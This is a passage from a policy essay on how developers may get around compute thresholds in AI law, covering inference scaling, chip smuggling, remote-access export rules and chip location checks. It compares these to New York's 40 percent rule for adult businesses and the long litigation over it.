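Ord's essay gives the fullest account of what this means for regulation. In his example, a developer uses 10,000 times as much inference compute on a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and it performs like one trained with 10²⁷. (The 0.7 rule gives about 6 × 10²⁶.) The model would fall below both the European and American thresholds despite performing like one above them. Ord thought OpenAI's deep research tool, which was based on o3, might already have outperformed a model pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP without having crossed that threshold.

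The plateaus are the main objection, as Ord recognises. Ruiloba Portilla concludes from them that the 10²⁷ example is too pessimistic and that training thresholds are still useful, but that they should allow for the improvement inference can bring. On the estimates above, that allowance would have to be around 100-fold for general tasks, and more for maths and coding. Lowering the EU's threshold 100-fold would bring it to 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's current indicative threshold for general-purpose models of any kind. An allowance that large would therefore remove most of the distinction between ordinary general-purpose models and the most capable ones.

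Ord also describes effects that would make regulators' work easier. After a large training run, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of the model. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing to perform well, the developer can run only 1 percent as many, so the model affects the world more gradually. The first systems that match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. Anyone who steals a model or downloads an open one would also still have to pay for the computing needed to run it.

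In October 2025 he published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, with more cautious claims. The original essay had a heading about "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but in the revision he writes that inference scaling would "complicate" it. He also added an exception to the point about theft. A thief who wants help with a few tasks, such as making a biological weapon, does not need to run the model at scale, and more models become good enough for that purpose as inference improves them. The reassuring effects therefore apply mostly to mass use, and the danger from a handful of tasks increases.

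### Why the thresholds leave it out

A threshold on training compute applies to a model before anyone uses it. If inference counted too, the same model would be covered when a mathematician had it reason for a million tokens but not when someone asked it for a recipe. The developer could not know the total in advance, because customers decide how much inference to buy. Ord describes this as the difference between regulating dangerous objects and regulating dangerous uses of objects.

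Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless propose counting inference compute. Their baseline would be the amount normal for a model trained in the most efficient proportions. They would convert any inference compute above that baseline into equivalent training compute and add it to the training total. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, they put the baseline at about 10¹¹ FLOP per request.

That baseline is too low for the rule to work as written. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in the proportions the Chinchilla paper recommended has about 90 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, therefore uses about 1,800 times the baseline. At their exchange rate, that would count as a 100-fold increase in training compute and put the model at 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators would first have to decide how long an ordinary answer is, and that figure would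 soon be out of date as people gave models longer jobs. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that regulators could monitor inference for the hundreds of models above 10²³ FLOP.

Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models that have had further training to help them benefit from heavy inference. The rule would still be tied to the model, and developers know whether they have done such training. But most leading models now have some training in reasoning, which makes it harder to decide which ones the lower threshold should cover. Ord accepts that his version is more complex and less clear than a single threshold. MIRI's proposed agreement includes a related limit, a ban on post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

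EU officials can also designate a capable model that is below the threshold. They could test it with a large inference budget before deciding.

### Using inference to train the next model

Developers also use inference to produce training data. A company can have a model attempt thousands of maths problems, keep the correct solutions and train a new model on them. The new model then quickly solves problems that the old one could solve only with many attempts.

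DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Ord describes, learned by repeating this process. A model suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search program ran the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead, so the two together played better than the model alone. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves that the search had favoured, then ran the search again with the improved model. Ord thinks that a similar loop might lead to explosive growth in the abilities of language models. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and few real tasks have such a reliable test of success.

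Because the EU follows Recital 111 and counts the computing behind private training data, discarded attempts included, this practice can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model of DeepSeek-V3's design on 14.8 trillion tokens, one trillion of which it generated with an earlier model of the same size, keeping one attempt in 100. Training takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating the data takes

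2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁴ = 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total is 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. If the company's customers had used the same 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to answer their own questions, none of that computing would have counted toward the threshold.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far AI companies have replaced large training runs with more computing at the time of use. Ruiloba Portilla found that conditions for doing so were improving, because the cost of running one standard set of tests at a given level of performance was falling by a median factor of 73 a year. That estimate is very uncertain. A weighted average gave a factor of about 32,000, and leaving out one group of models reduced the estimate to 27.

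### Rules at the point of use

If training thresholds miss what happens after release, regulators could put duties on inference. Samar Ansari's survey *Beyond Training* lists 20 ways of doing this, grouped into those that monitor how people use a model, those that verify what is happening, and those that enforce limits. Verification includes checking that a provider is running the model it claims to, and reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Ansari judges that 15 of the 20 have a technical basis already in commercial use. A second person independently rated seven of the methods, and agreed with Ansari on five and differed by one step on the other two.

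A usage monitor that a company built to bill customers or catch spam works because the company wants it to, so its commercial use does not show that it is ready for regulators. Ansari finds the methods workable only if the provider cooperates and the user has low to moderate skill. None is adequate against a provider backed by a capable state. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the limits built into it, although a platform's external controls may remain. The methods largely do not reach people who run open models on their own machines.

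Monitoring inference also intrudes more on users' privacy than monitoring training, which tells an official about one company's project. An official who checks individual queries may learn about a customer's illness, legal trouble or politics. Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring is much less developed than the technology.

A rule could require providers to report only how much inference each customer buys. Providers already count tokens for billing, so they would need to collect little new information. But a careful offender could spread requests over many accounts, and a large total doesn't show whether a customer is searching for software flaws or proving theorems. To find that out, the provider would have to read the customer's requests. It would be more proportionate to use the totals as a filter and let officials see the content only when they have a specific reason to suspect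 a customer. Requiring cloud providers to identify their customers could support such a system.

### Regulation or engineering?

When British planners changed the relative cost of large and small stores, the chains most exposed to the change were the ones that shrank their stores. Nothing similar links AI thresholds to the growth of inference. OpenAI released o1 almost a year before the EU's duties applied and more than a year before California's did. Ord attributes the growth to only modest gains from larger pre-training runs, possibly because good data was running out, and to developers' discovery at the same time that longer reasoning worked.

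The change also did not keep every developer below the thresholds. Ord reports that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP on Grok 4's post-training alone, roughly as much as on its pre-training. A company trying to stay below the American threshold would not have done that. The savings from a smaller model can also be far larger than the cost of complying. In the earlier example, the company saves about $63 million in training at 2024 prices and would have the same reason to choose the smaller model if no threshold existed.

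Engineering and price therefore explain this shift much better than regulation does, at least so far. The thresholds may still affect smaller developers, for whom compliance is a larger share of the cost, particularly those selling specialised maths or programming tools, where inference replaces the most training. To detect this, researchers would need to show that developers combine heavy inference with training runs just below a threshold more often where the rules apply than where they don't. The public data on training compute are too poor to show even ordinary bunching below a threshold, and companies publish even less about how much inference their customers use.

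## Moving to computing the rule does not reach

A developer can also train the model as planned but on computers the rule does not cover, much as a retailer can build a full-sized store just across the county line. The best evidence of AI computing moving this way comes from American controls on chip exports to China. Those controls deny companies chips, while the AI laws described earlier attach safety duties to large training runs, so the evidence is an imperfect guide to what developers would do to avoid a safety duty.

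### Measuring leakage

As a formula, the definition of leakage given earlier is

leakage = rise in uncovered activity / fall in covered activity.

If covered computing falls by 100 units and uncovered computing rises by 30, leakage is 30 percent, and total computing still falls by 70 units. Researchers have to measure both changes against what would have happened without the rule, so a data centre that a company would have built abroad anyway does not count as leakage.

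Harm can leak at a different rate from activity. If a unit of uncovered computing does h times as much harm as a unit of covered computing, then

harm leakage = h × leakage.

With 30 percent leakage, harm leakage is 15 percent if h is 0.5 and 60 percent if h is 2. If h is above about 3.3, the rule increases total harm. h could be low if the uncovered computers are less reliable or harder to use. It could be high if a laboratory that hides a project from inspectors also skips safety tests, or if the developers who move are the ones most willing to take risks.

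This calculation assumes that harm is proportional to computing, but training a dangerous model may require some minimum amount. Although the rule reduced computing by 70 units, the 30 units that moved are enough to train a model that needs 25 units, but not one that needs 40. *The Closing Window* applies similar reasoning to a ban on large training runs. Even if inspectors can track most of the world's chips, the rest may be enough for one large unmonitored run.

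Distance also gives less protection from AI models than from stores. A store built far enough across the county line keeps its traffic out of the county, but people in the regulating country can use a model trained abroad as soon as its developer puts it online.

### Where the computing can go

A developer's simplest option is to build or rent a data centre in another country, where inspectors from the regulating country have no right to enter the site.

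A developer may not need to leave the country if it can rent from a cloud provider that has no duty to report large customers. The regulator then depends on the developer to declare its own training run. President Biden tried to deal with this through an executive order that required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, as Ansari describes, but that duty ended when President Trump revoked the order.

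Unregistered and smuggled chips are harder to find because they may have no reliable paperwork. Investigators normally trace chips through bank payments and shipping records, but *The Closing Window* warns that smuggled chips may not appear in either.

Finally, activity can move to privately owned hardware running an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. The original developer has already trained the model, so nobody has to move a training run. *The Closing Window* estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Llama 3.1 405B, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up about 405 gigabytes, so it fits on a standard server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. Such a server cost around $250,000 in 2025, which many companies could afford. Rules that rely on large cloud providers do not reach the server's owner, a gap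 that *Beyond Training* also identifies.

### How legal reach changes the incentive

If a rule depends on where training takes place, a developer can escape it by training elsewhere. Its staff do not have to move, because they can control a rented cluster over the internet. If compliance costs $20 million and using a foreign data centre adds $5 million to the cost of the run, the developer saves $15 million by training abroad and can still sell the model at home.

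Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends on where the developer offers the model. A company that puts a model on the EU market has the same duties whether it trains the model in Texas, Malaysia or France. To avoid them, it has to give up its European sales. A company that expects to earn $500 million in Europe would not do this to save $20 million, but one that expects to earn $5 million might. A market-based rule is therefore most likely to drive away small sellers and products with few European customers. It also does little to constrain a model that a company with no European business keeps for its own use.

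Companies have withheld AI products from the EU, but the best-known cases had little to do with compute thresholds. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta's concern was data protection law, particularly the use of Europeans' data for training. When the models came out that September, their licence excluded developers based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with them. The largest of these models had 90 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, a text model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that Meta had released two months earlier without excluding Europe.

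Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, from the EU that year, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It released the features on European iPhones in spring 2025. Both companies wanted the EU to change its rules, which gave them a reason to blame regulation publicly. The cases show that large companies will sometimes delay a product over European law, but not that the AI Act's threshold has caused such a delay, since the duties attached to it did not yet apply.

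American export controls have a third kind of reach, which depends on the hardware. The United States claims authority over advanced chips made with American technology even after a company in another country has bought them. Moving the chips or selling the finished model elsewhere does not end that authority. To avoid the controls legally, a developer needs either chips made without American technology or a permitted way to use American chips, which renting seemed to be for several years.

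### Renting chips outside China

When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, demand appeared in nearby countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, ranking well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Data centres there could rent computing to Chinese companies.

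In October 2023 American officials barred chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether the ban covered a Chinese company that only rented time on the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older official guidance that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

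*The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites an S&P Global report that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The figure covers all data-centre capacity, which can hold ordinary servers as well as restricted AI chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to estimate the AI computing available to Chinese companies from every source. It measured computing in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100.

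| Source of computing | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

Remote use is the largest source, at more than a third of the total, but it is also the one ChinaTalk is least sure about. The estimate comes from a simulation that draws random values from assumed ranges for known projects, such as a ByteDance cluster in Johor, then multiplies the result to account for undiscovered projects. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models would need, came to nearly the same total. This lends some support to the 2.8 million total, but not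 to its split among the four sources.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use much of this remote computing for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That reason seems weak, because chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building during training. Engineers in Beijing can start a run in Johor and wait for the results. The delay would be a more serious obstacle if the rented chips were spread over many small sites.

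The table also does not give a leakage rate, which depends on how many legal purchases by Chinese companies the export controls prevented. Smuggled and remotely used chips together come to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Assuming the controls caused all of the smuggling and remote use, two invented figures for lost purchases show how much the rate could vary. Leakage would be about 50 percent if the controls had prevented purchases of 3 million, and 25 percent if they had prevented 6 million. Chinese companies also have customers abroad and would have used some foreign data centres without controls, which would make leakage lower.

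### The American rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 the United States introduced a rule against renting computing to get around the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, decides each application individually. Data centres that already provided that much have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect.

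The rule has its own size threshold, which National Law Review gives as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,832. A data centre crosses the threshold when it provides Chinese and other restricted customers with 758 H100s.

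Under the fairly optimistic assumptions Scher and colleagues made for their draft treaty, 758 H100s would take about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than four years to reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing to train a substantial model, but training one of the largest would be slow.

The bureau included an aggregation rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if only digital links connect them. The rule resembles the same-purpose test for neighbouring shops. It may not cover a customer who rents smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, since each provider could be below the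 limit.

According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre's customer that trains or provides models for a Chinese company, so using an intermediary does not avoid the rule. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt. Another gap, according to National Law Review, is that chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent computing in Virginia that would need a licence in Malaysia.

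The bureau's legal authority for the rule is in doubt. It now says its 2023 rule already restricted remote access to a data centre when restricted companies are its main users. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the extension. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. If a court decides that renting out computing is not an export, much of the rule could fail.

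Companies have already begun to respond. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where the rule also introduced a general licence requirement because of smuggling risks. Nvidia also warned specialised AI cloud companies to keep Chinese clients to 49 percent of their business. The bureau reads the 2023 rule as setting a 50 percent test, so Nvidia was in effect advising customers to stay just below a threshold.

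### How many chips smugglers have moved

Researchers have to estimate the amount of smuggled computing from court cases, press reports and sales advertisements. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing but a third of China's.

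Epoch made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it started from alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, reduced the count to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and increased it to allow for undetected cases. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, then added an allowance for chips that buyers import directly. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000.

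Both depend on numbers that nobody knows well. Epoch assumed that journalists and officials had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling. If they had correctly identified 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 250,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 2 million at 10 percent. For the volume per seller, Epoch used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known allegations. In one, American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate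 with investigators. If the missing chips were found in another legal data centre, Epoch's total for the alleged cases would fall by almost 40 percent.

Other estimates are similar, but they overlap too much to count as independent confirmation. A study by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk built on that estimate for its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch followed the same approach for the half of its estimate based on sellers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, equal to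 one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. That estimate probably rests on much of the same evidence.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy chips equivalent to about 180,000 H100s. A sixfold gap is hard to explain by the innocent causes, such as different valuations, that often make countries' trade records disagree.

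Nvidia has called the diversion found so far insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, since even the alleged cases equal roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Nvidia has an interest in a low number, though the company is right that courts have not yet confirmed most of the allegations.

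American policy has also changed the incentive to smuggle. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips sold to China. The Korea Times reports that American chipmakers later received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips there, including Nvidia's H200. A company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for one, though it may still want the newer chips that remain restricted.

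### Would a safety threshold cause the same movement?

This evidence concerns how companies respond when a government denies them chips, and it includes no case of a developer moving a training run to avoid a safety threshold.

A Chinese company under export controls cannot buy the best chips by paying a fixed compliance cost, so it may be willing to pay a lot for another way to get computing power. A developer above the EU's threshold has very different incentives, because it can keep its chips, train its model and carry out the required tests.

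The price of smuggled chips shows how large this difference is. Epoch reports that they may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At about $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, so a buyer would have to pay at least $150 million extra for smuggled ones, and nobody would do that to avoid a compliance cost of $20 million. Renting abroad is much more plausible, because it is often legal and may cost little more than renting at home, but it does not help a developer avoid a market-based rule.

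The evidence from chip controls is more relevant to a cap such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that wanted to exceed the cap could not both comply and continue the project, so it would be in much the same position as a Chinese company that cannot buy chips. It would also need only a small share of the chips on the existing black market. On the same assumptions as before, 6,600 H100s, or 1 percent of Epoch's median estimate, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months.

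### Customer checks by cloud providers

Regulators could ask cloud providers to find out who their large customers are, who owns them and what they plan to do. Ansari describes a version in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, so they would not have to look at the customer's data or code.

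Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2.8 million H100-hours, so a provider might warn officials when a customer reaches half that, 1.4 million. But if the customer divides the work equally among four providers, each counts only 700,000. Ansari accepts that customers can split their computing across providers or countries in this way. Officials could add up the totals, but only if the four providers knew they were serving the same company and were all in countries that require them to report.

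A provider could also try to recognise training from a cluster's use of electricity, memory and network connections. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but they perform worse when customers spread training over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

The American remote-access rule makes chip sellers responsible for customer checks too. National Law Review explains that a seller must collect the data centre's screening of its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A foreign data centre that needs chips therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, even if its own government requires no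 checks. That reason is weaker for a data centre that already has all the chips it wants, and no customer check covers companies that own their hardware.

### Chip registers and location checks

A register like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would help with privately owned hardware if officials could check that each chip was still where its owner had registered it. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities have already hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted.

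A more general method estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. An owner can delay the answer but cannot speed up the signal, so the chip cannot be made to appear closer than it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that developers could add this to chips fairly cheaply through software alone, and that it would work best together with a central register.

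In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where chips are. Infobae reports that inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip would each satisfy the bill, and that signals are the hardest to evade. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. In November 2026 the Senate was considering including the bill in the annual defence legislation.

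Nvidia has since adopted part of the idea. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. If a chip stops responding, officials can still learn something, because its last known owner has to explain where it went.

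Location checks would not have revealed the remote use of chips in Johor, since those chips were where their owners said they were. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection with the example of a server in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Chip Security Act would also not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect. That would be more effective against smuggling, but whoever controls the licences could disable other people's computers, which foreign buyers may not accept.

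### International agreement

If enough governments adopted the same rule, training would have fewer places to move. The United States is trying to get part of this effect through pressure. Under the remote-access rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips. This threat depends on American control of the chip supply, so it weakens as Chinese companies make more of their own chips.

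An agreement that included China would not have that weakness, but each side would need to know that the other was complying. *The Closing Window* points out that governments may keep AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let foreign inspectors in. Even an honest government might be unable to prove that it had no undeclared chips. Some governments might also stockpile chips before an agreement took effect. A few countries outside the agreement might be manageable, unless they had enough chips for large training runs.

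Chips that report their own use may take longer to arrive than Scher and colleagues expect. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get enough of them into use. The counters already built into H100s are a cheaper starting point, though Ansari considers them weak against a determined owner because they were designed to find faults.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. An agreement that began with those factories would cover a growing share of the world's computing as older chips wore out.

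## Changing the rule: new numbers, tests of substance and coverage of firms

Registers and customer checks help officials find activity that has moved outside a rule. Legislators can also change the rule, by choosing a new number, adding a test of what a shop or model is really like, or covering whole companies. New York City added such a test to its zoning rules for sex shops and strip clubs, then spent more than two decades defending it in court.

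### New York's 40 percent rule

New York had 177 businesses selling sexually explicit material or entertainment in 1993, up from 131 in 1984, according to the federal trial ruling in *689 Eatery Corp. v. City of New York* (Liman, 2024). City planners studied the effects of these businesses in 1994. Of the estate agents who answered their survey, 80 percent thought such a business would lower nearby property values. The planners' own figures did not conclusively show that the businesses increased crime or lowered property values.

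In October 1995 the City Council barred "adult establishments" from residential zones and most commercial and manufacturing zones. Elsewhere, they had to be at least 500 feet from schools, houses of worship and one another.

A business counted as an adult establishment if a "substantial portion" of it was adult. The planners did not want to cover art galleries or ordinary video shops with a small adult section, so they suggested 40 percent of floor area as a guideline. They expected exceptions, such as a shop that packed a lot of adult stock into a small space.

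More than 100 businesses sued, arguing that "substantial portion" was too vague. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Rudofsky, Dubno and Nye, 2025), filed on behalf of some of the businesses, states that the city's Department of Buildings responded by confirming that a business less than 40 percent adult complied, and that the plaintiffs dropped that claim. The department's written guidelines of 1998 covered any business where at least 40 percent of the stock, or of the floor area open to customers, was adult. People called this the 60/40 rule.

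Businesses adapted quickly. By the petition's count, 136 adult businesses remained in 2000, and 101 of them were below 40 percent. According to *59 Murray Enters. v. City of New York* (2025), a federal appeals ruling from the Second Circuit, many bookshops bought old instructional videos, kung-fu films and cartoons in bulk and sometimes left them in open boxes on the floor.

Others changed much more. *For the People Theatres of N.Y., Inc. v City of New York* (York, 2012), a state trial ruling, describes three venues that formally complied. Show World in Manhattan threw out private booths worth about $100,000, cut its adult area to less than 20 percent and staged plays by Chekhov and Shakespeare. Wiggles, a club in Queens, had a coat check, some seating and a pool table in its non-adult section. The VIP Club had an upstairs restaurant that drew customers for its sushi, but its dancers also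 gave private lap dances there.

The city took action against the businesses it considered shams, including Les Hommes, a Manhattan book and video shop for gay men. The trial judge found that only 24 percent of its stock was adult. But the shop offered its non-adult videos only for sale, not for rent, and had hardly added to them in months, so the judge ruled that they did not count as stock, and an appeals court agreed.

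In December 1999 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, unanimously reversed that decision. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *City of New York v. Les Hommes*, the ordinary videos were on racks at the front of the shop, and customers had bought 52 of them over several months. The city's guidelines mentioned only amounts of stock and floor space, so the judges refused to consider whether the videos were profitable or the owner sincerely wanted to sell them. They also applied the general principle that courts read zoning rules in the property owner's favour.

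### From a percentage to a list of features

The City Council amended the rule on 31 October 2001. It dropped the percentage for clubs, so that regular topless dancing in any part of a club now made the whole club an adult establishment. It kept the 40 percent test for bookshops but stopped counting a shop's ordinary stock if the shop had any one of eight features. Kapnick (2015), in *For the People Theatres of N.Y., Inc. v City of New York*, a state appeal ruling, reproduces the list:

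- customers have to walk through the adult section to reach other stock;
- the shop has private booths for adult films or live shows;
- customers have to pay for ordinary stock in an area that contains adult stock;
- ordinary stock is only for sale, while adult stock is for sale or rent;
- the shop has more adult titles than ordinary ones;
- the shop keeps minors out of the whole shop or any section with ordinary stock;
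- the sign for adult stock is out of proportion to that stock's share of the shop;
- the window display is out of proportion in the same way.

The Commissioner of Buildings could add other features by regulation.

An owner could still check most of this list without a lawyer. The list was also harder to get around than a percentage, because any one feature was enough to trigger the rule and some of the features were probably worth a lot to the business. A shop can move its cash register in an afternoon, but removing the booths may cost it much of its income. Nvidia, by contrast, gave up little of its chips' value when it redesigned them for China.

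The 2001 rule could also cover businesses that had really changed. The Pussycat Lounge, a topless club, often had more customers at the concerts upstairs than in the adult section below. That could help the club under the 40 percent rule, but it made no difference under the 2001 rule.

### A quarter of a century in court

The businesses challenged the amendments in 2002, arguing that they violated the right to free speech. The courts kept changing direction.

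| Year | Court | Outcome for the 2001 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | State trial court | Struck down |
| 2005 | State appeals court | Upheld |
| 2005 | New York Court of Appeals | Sent back for trial |
| 2010 | State trial court | Upheld |
| 2011 | State appeals court | Sent back again |
| 2012 | State trial court | Struck down |
| 2015 | State appeals court | Struck down |
| 2017 | New York Court of Appeals | Upheld |
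| 2019 | Federal trial court | Temporarily blocked |
| 2024 | Federal trial court | Upheld |
| 2025 | Federal appeals court | Upheld |

The state courts disagreed mainly about what the city had to prove. In 2005 the Court of Appeals said the city had to show only that businesses below 40 percent still had a "predominant, ongoing focus" on sex, like the businesses in the 1994 study. It did not have to show that they caused crime or lowered property values. The trial court found in 2010 that the city had met this standard. An appeals court then told the trial court to apply a stricter one, and in 2012 the trial court reached the opposite conclusion, although the city had added no new evidence.

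York accepted expert evidence that crime did not rise when one of these clubs opened or fall when one closed, and that property values tended to be higher nearby. But higher courts had told the trial court to compare the businesses' character, not their effects. The test of substance was therefore another proxy. It was better than a percentage at identifying stock kept only to meet the rule, such as boxes of unwanted kung-fu films, but its connection to harm depended on an old study of a different set of businesses.

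The Court of Appeals upheld the amendments in June 2017. In *For the People Theatres of N.Y., Inc. v City of New York*, Fahey (2017) wrote for the court that the city had shown that the businesses kept their predominant focus on sex. CityLand's *City's Adult Use Zoning Rules Upheld* explains that the lower courts had demanded too much, since the city needed only relevant evidence that reasonably supported its conclusion. That September, the law firm Farrell Fritz wrote in *Adult Entertainment Industry Loses Another Challenge* (2017) that the litigation "appears to be over".

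The city held off enforcement, as KSL's *NYC's long war on storefront porn reaches new tipping point* reported, and the clubs still had federal cases that had been on hold since the early 2000s. A federal judge blocked the amendments in September 2019. Judge Liman upheld them on 9 February 2024, and the Second Circuit affirmed his ruling on 8 July 2025 in an order that sets no precedent. Justice Sotomayor refused on 31 October 2025 to block enforcement while the businesses sought a further appeal, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *59 Murray Enterprises, Inc. v. City of New York* (2025). They filed their petition that November. SCOTUSblog's *59 Murray Enterprises, Inc. v. City of New York* (2025) describes the restrictions as "enacted in 2001 but never enforced".

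During those 24 years, owners who had rebuilt their premises to satisfy the 40 percent rule did not know whether they would have to move or close. The city also gained little from the rule. According to the petition, the number of businesses below 40 percent, the rule's targets, fell by about two-thirds, from 101 in 2000 to 32 in 2022. This decline came before the city enforced the rule and was probably due to the internet and rising rents.

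Most legislators would not face such a long delay, because American courts examine restrictions on sexual expression more closely than ordinary limits on store size. The Les Hommes decision is more widely relevant, because it shows that a court may hold officials to a bare number they have published, however obvious the evasion. New York's planners had foreseen exceptions in 1995, and the city could have avoided trouble by writing a fuller version of them into the rule from the start. The EU did something similar when it let the European Commission designate AI models below its compute threshold.

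### Moving the number

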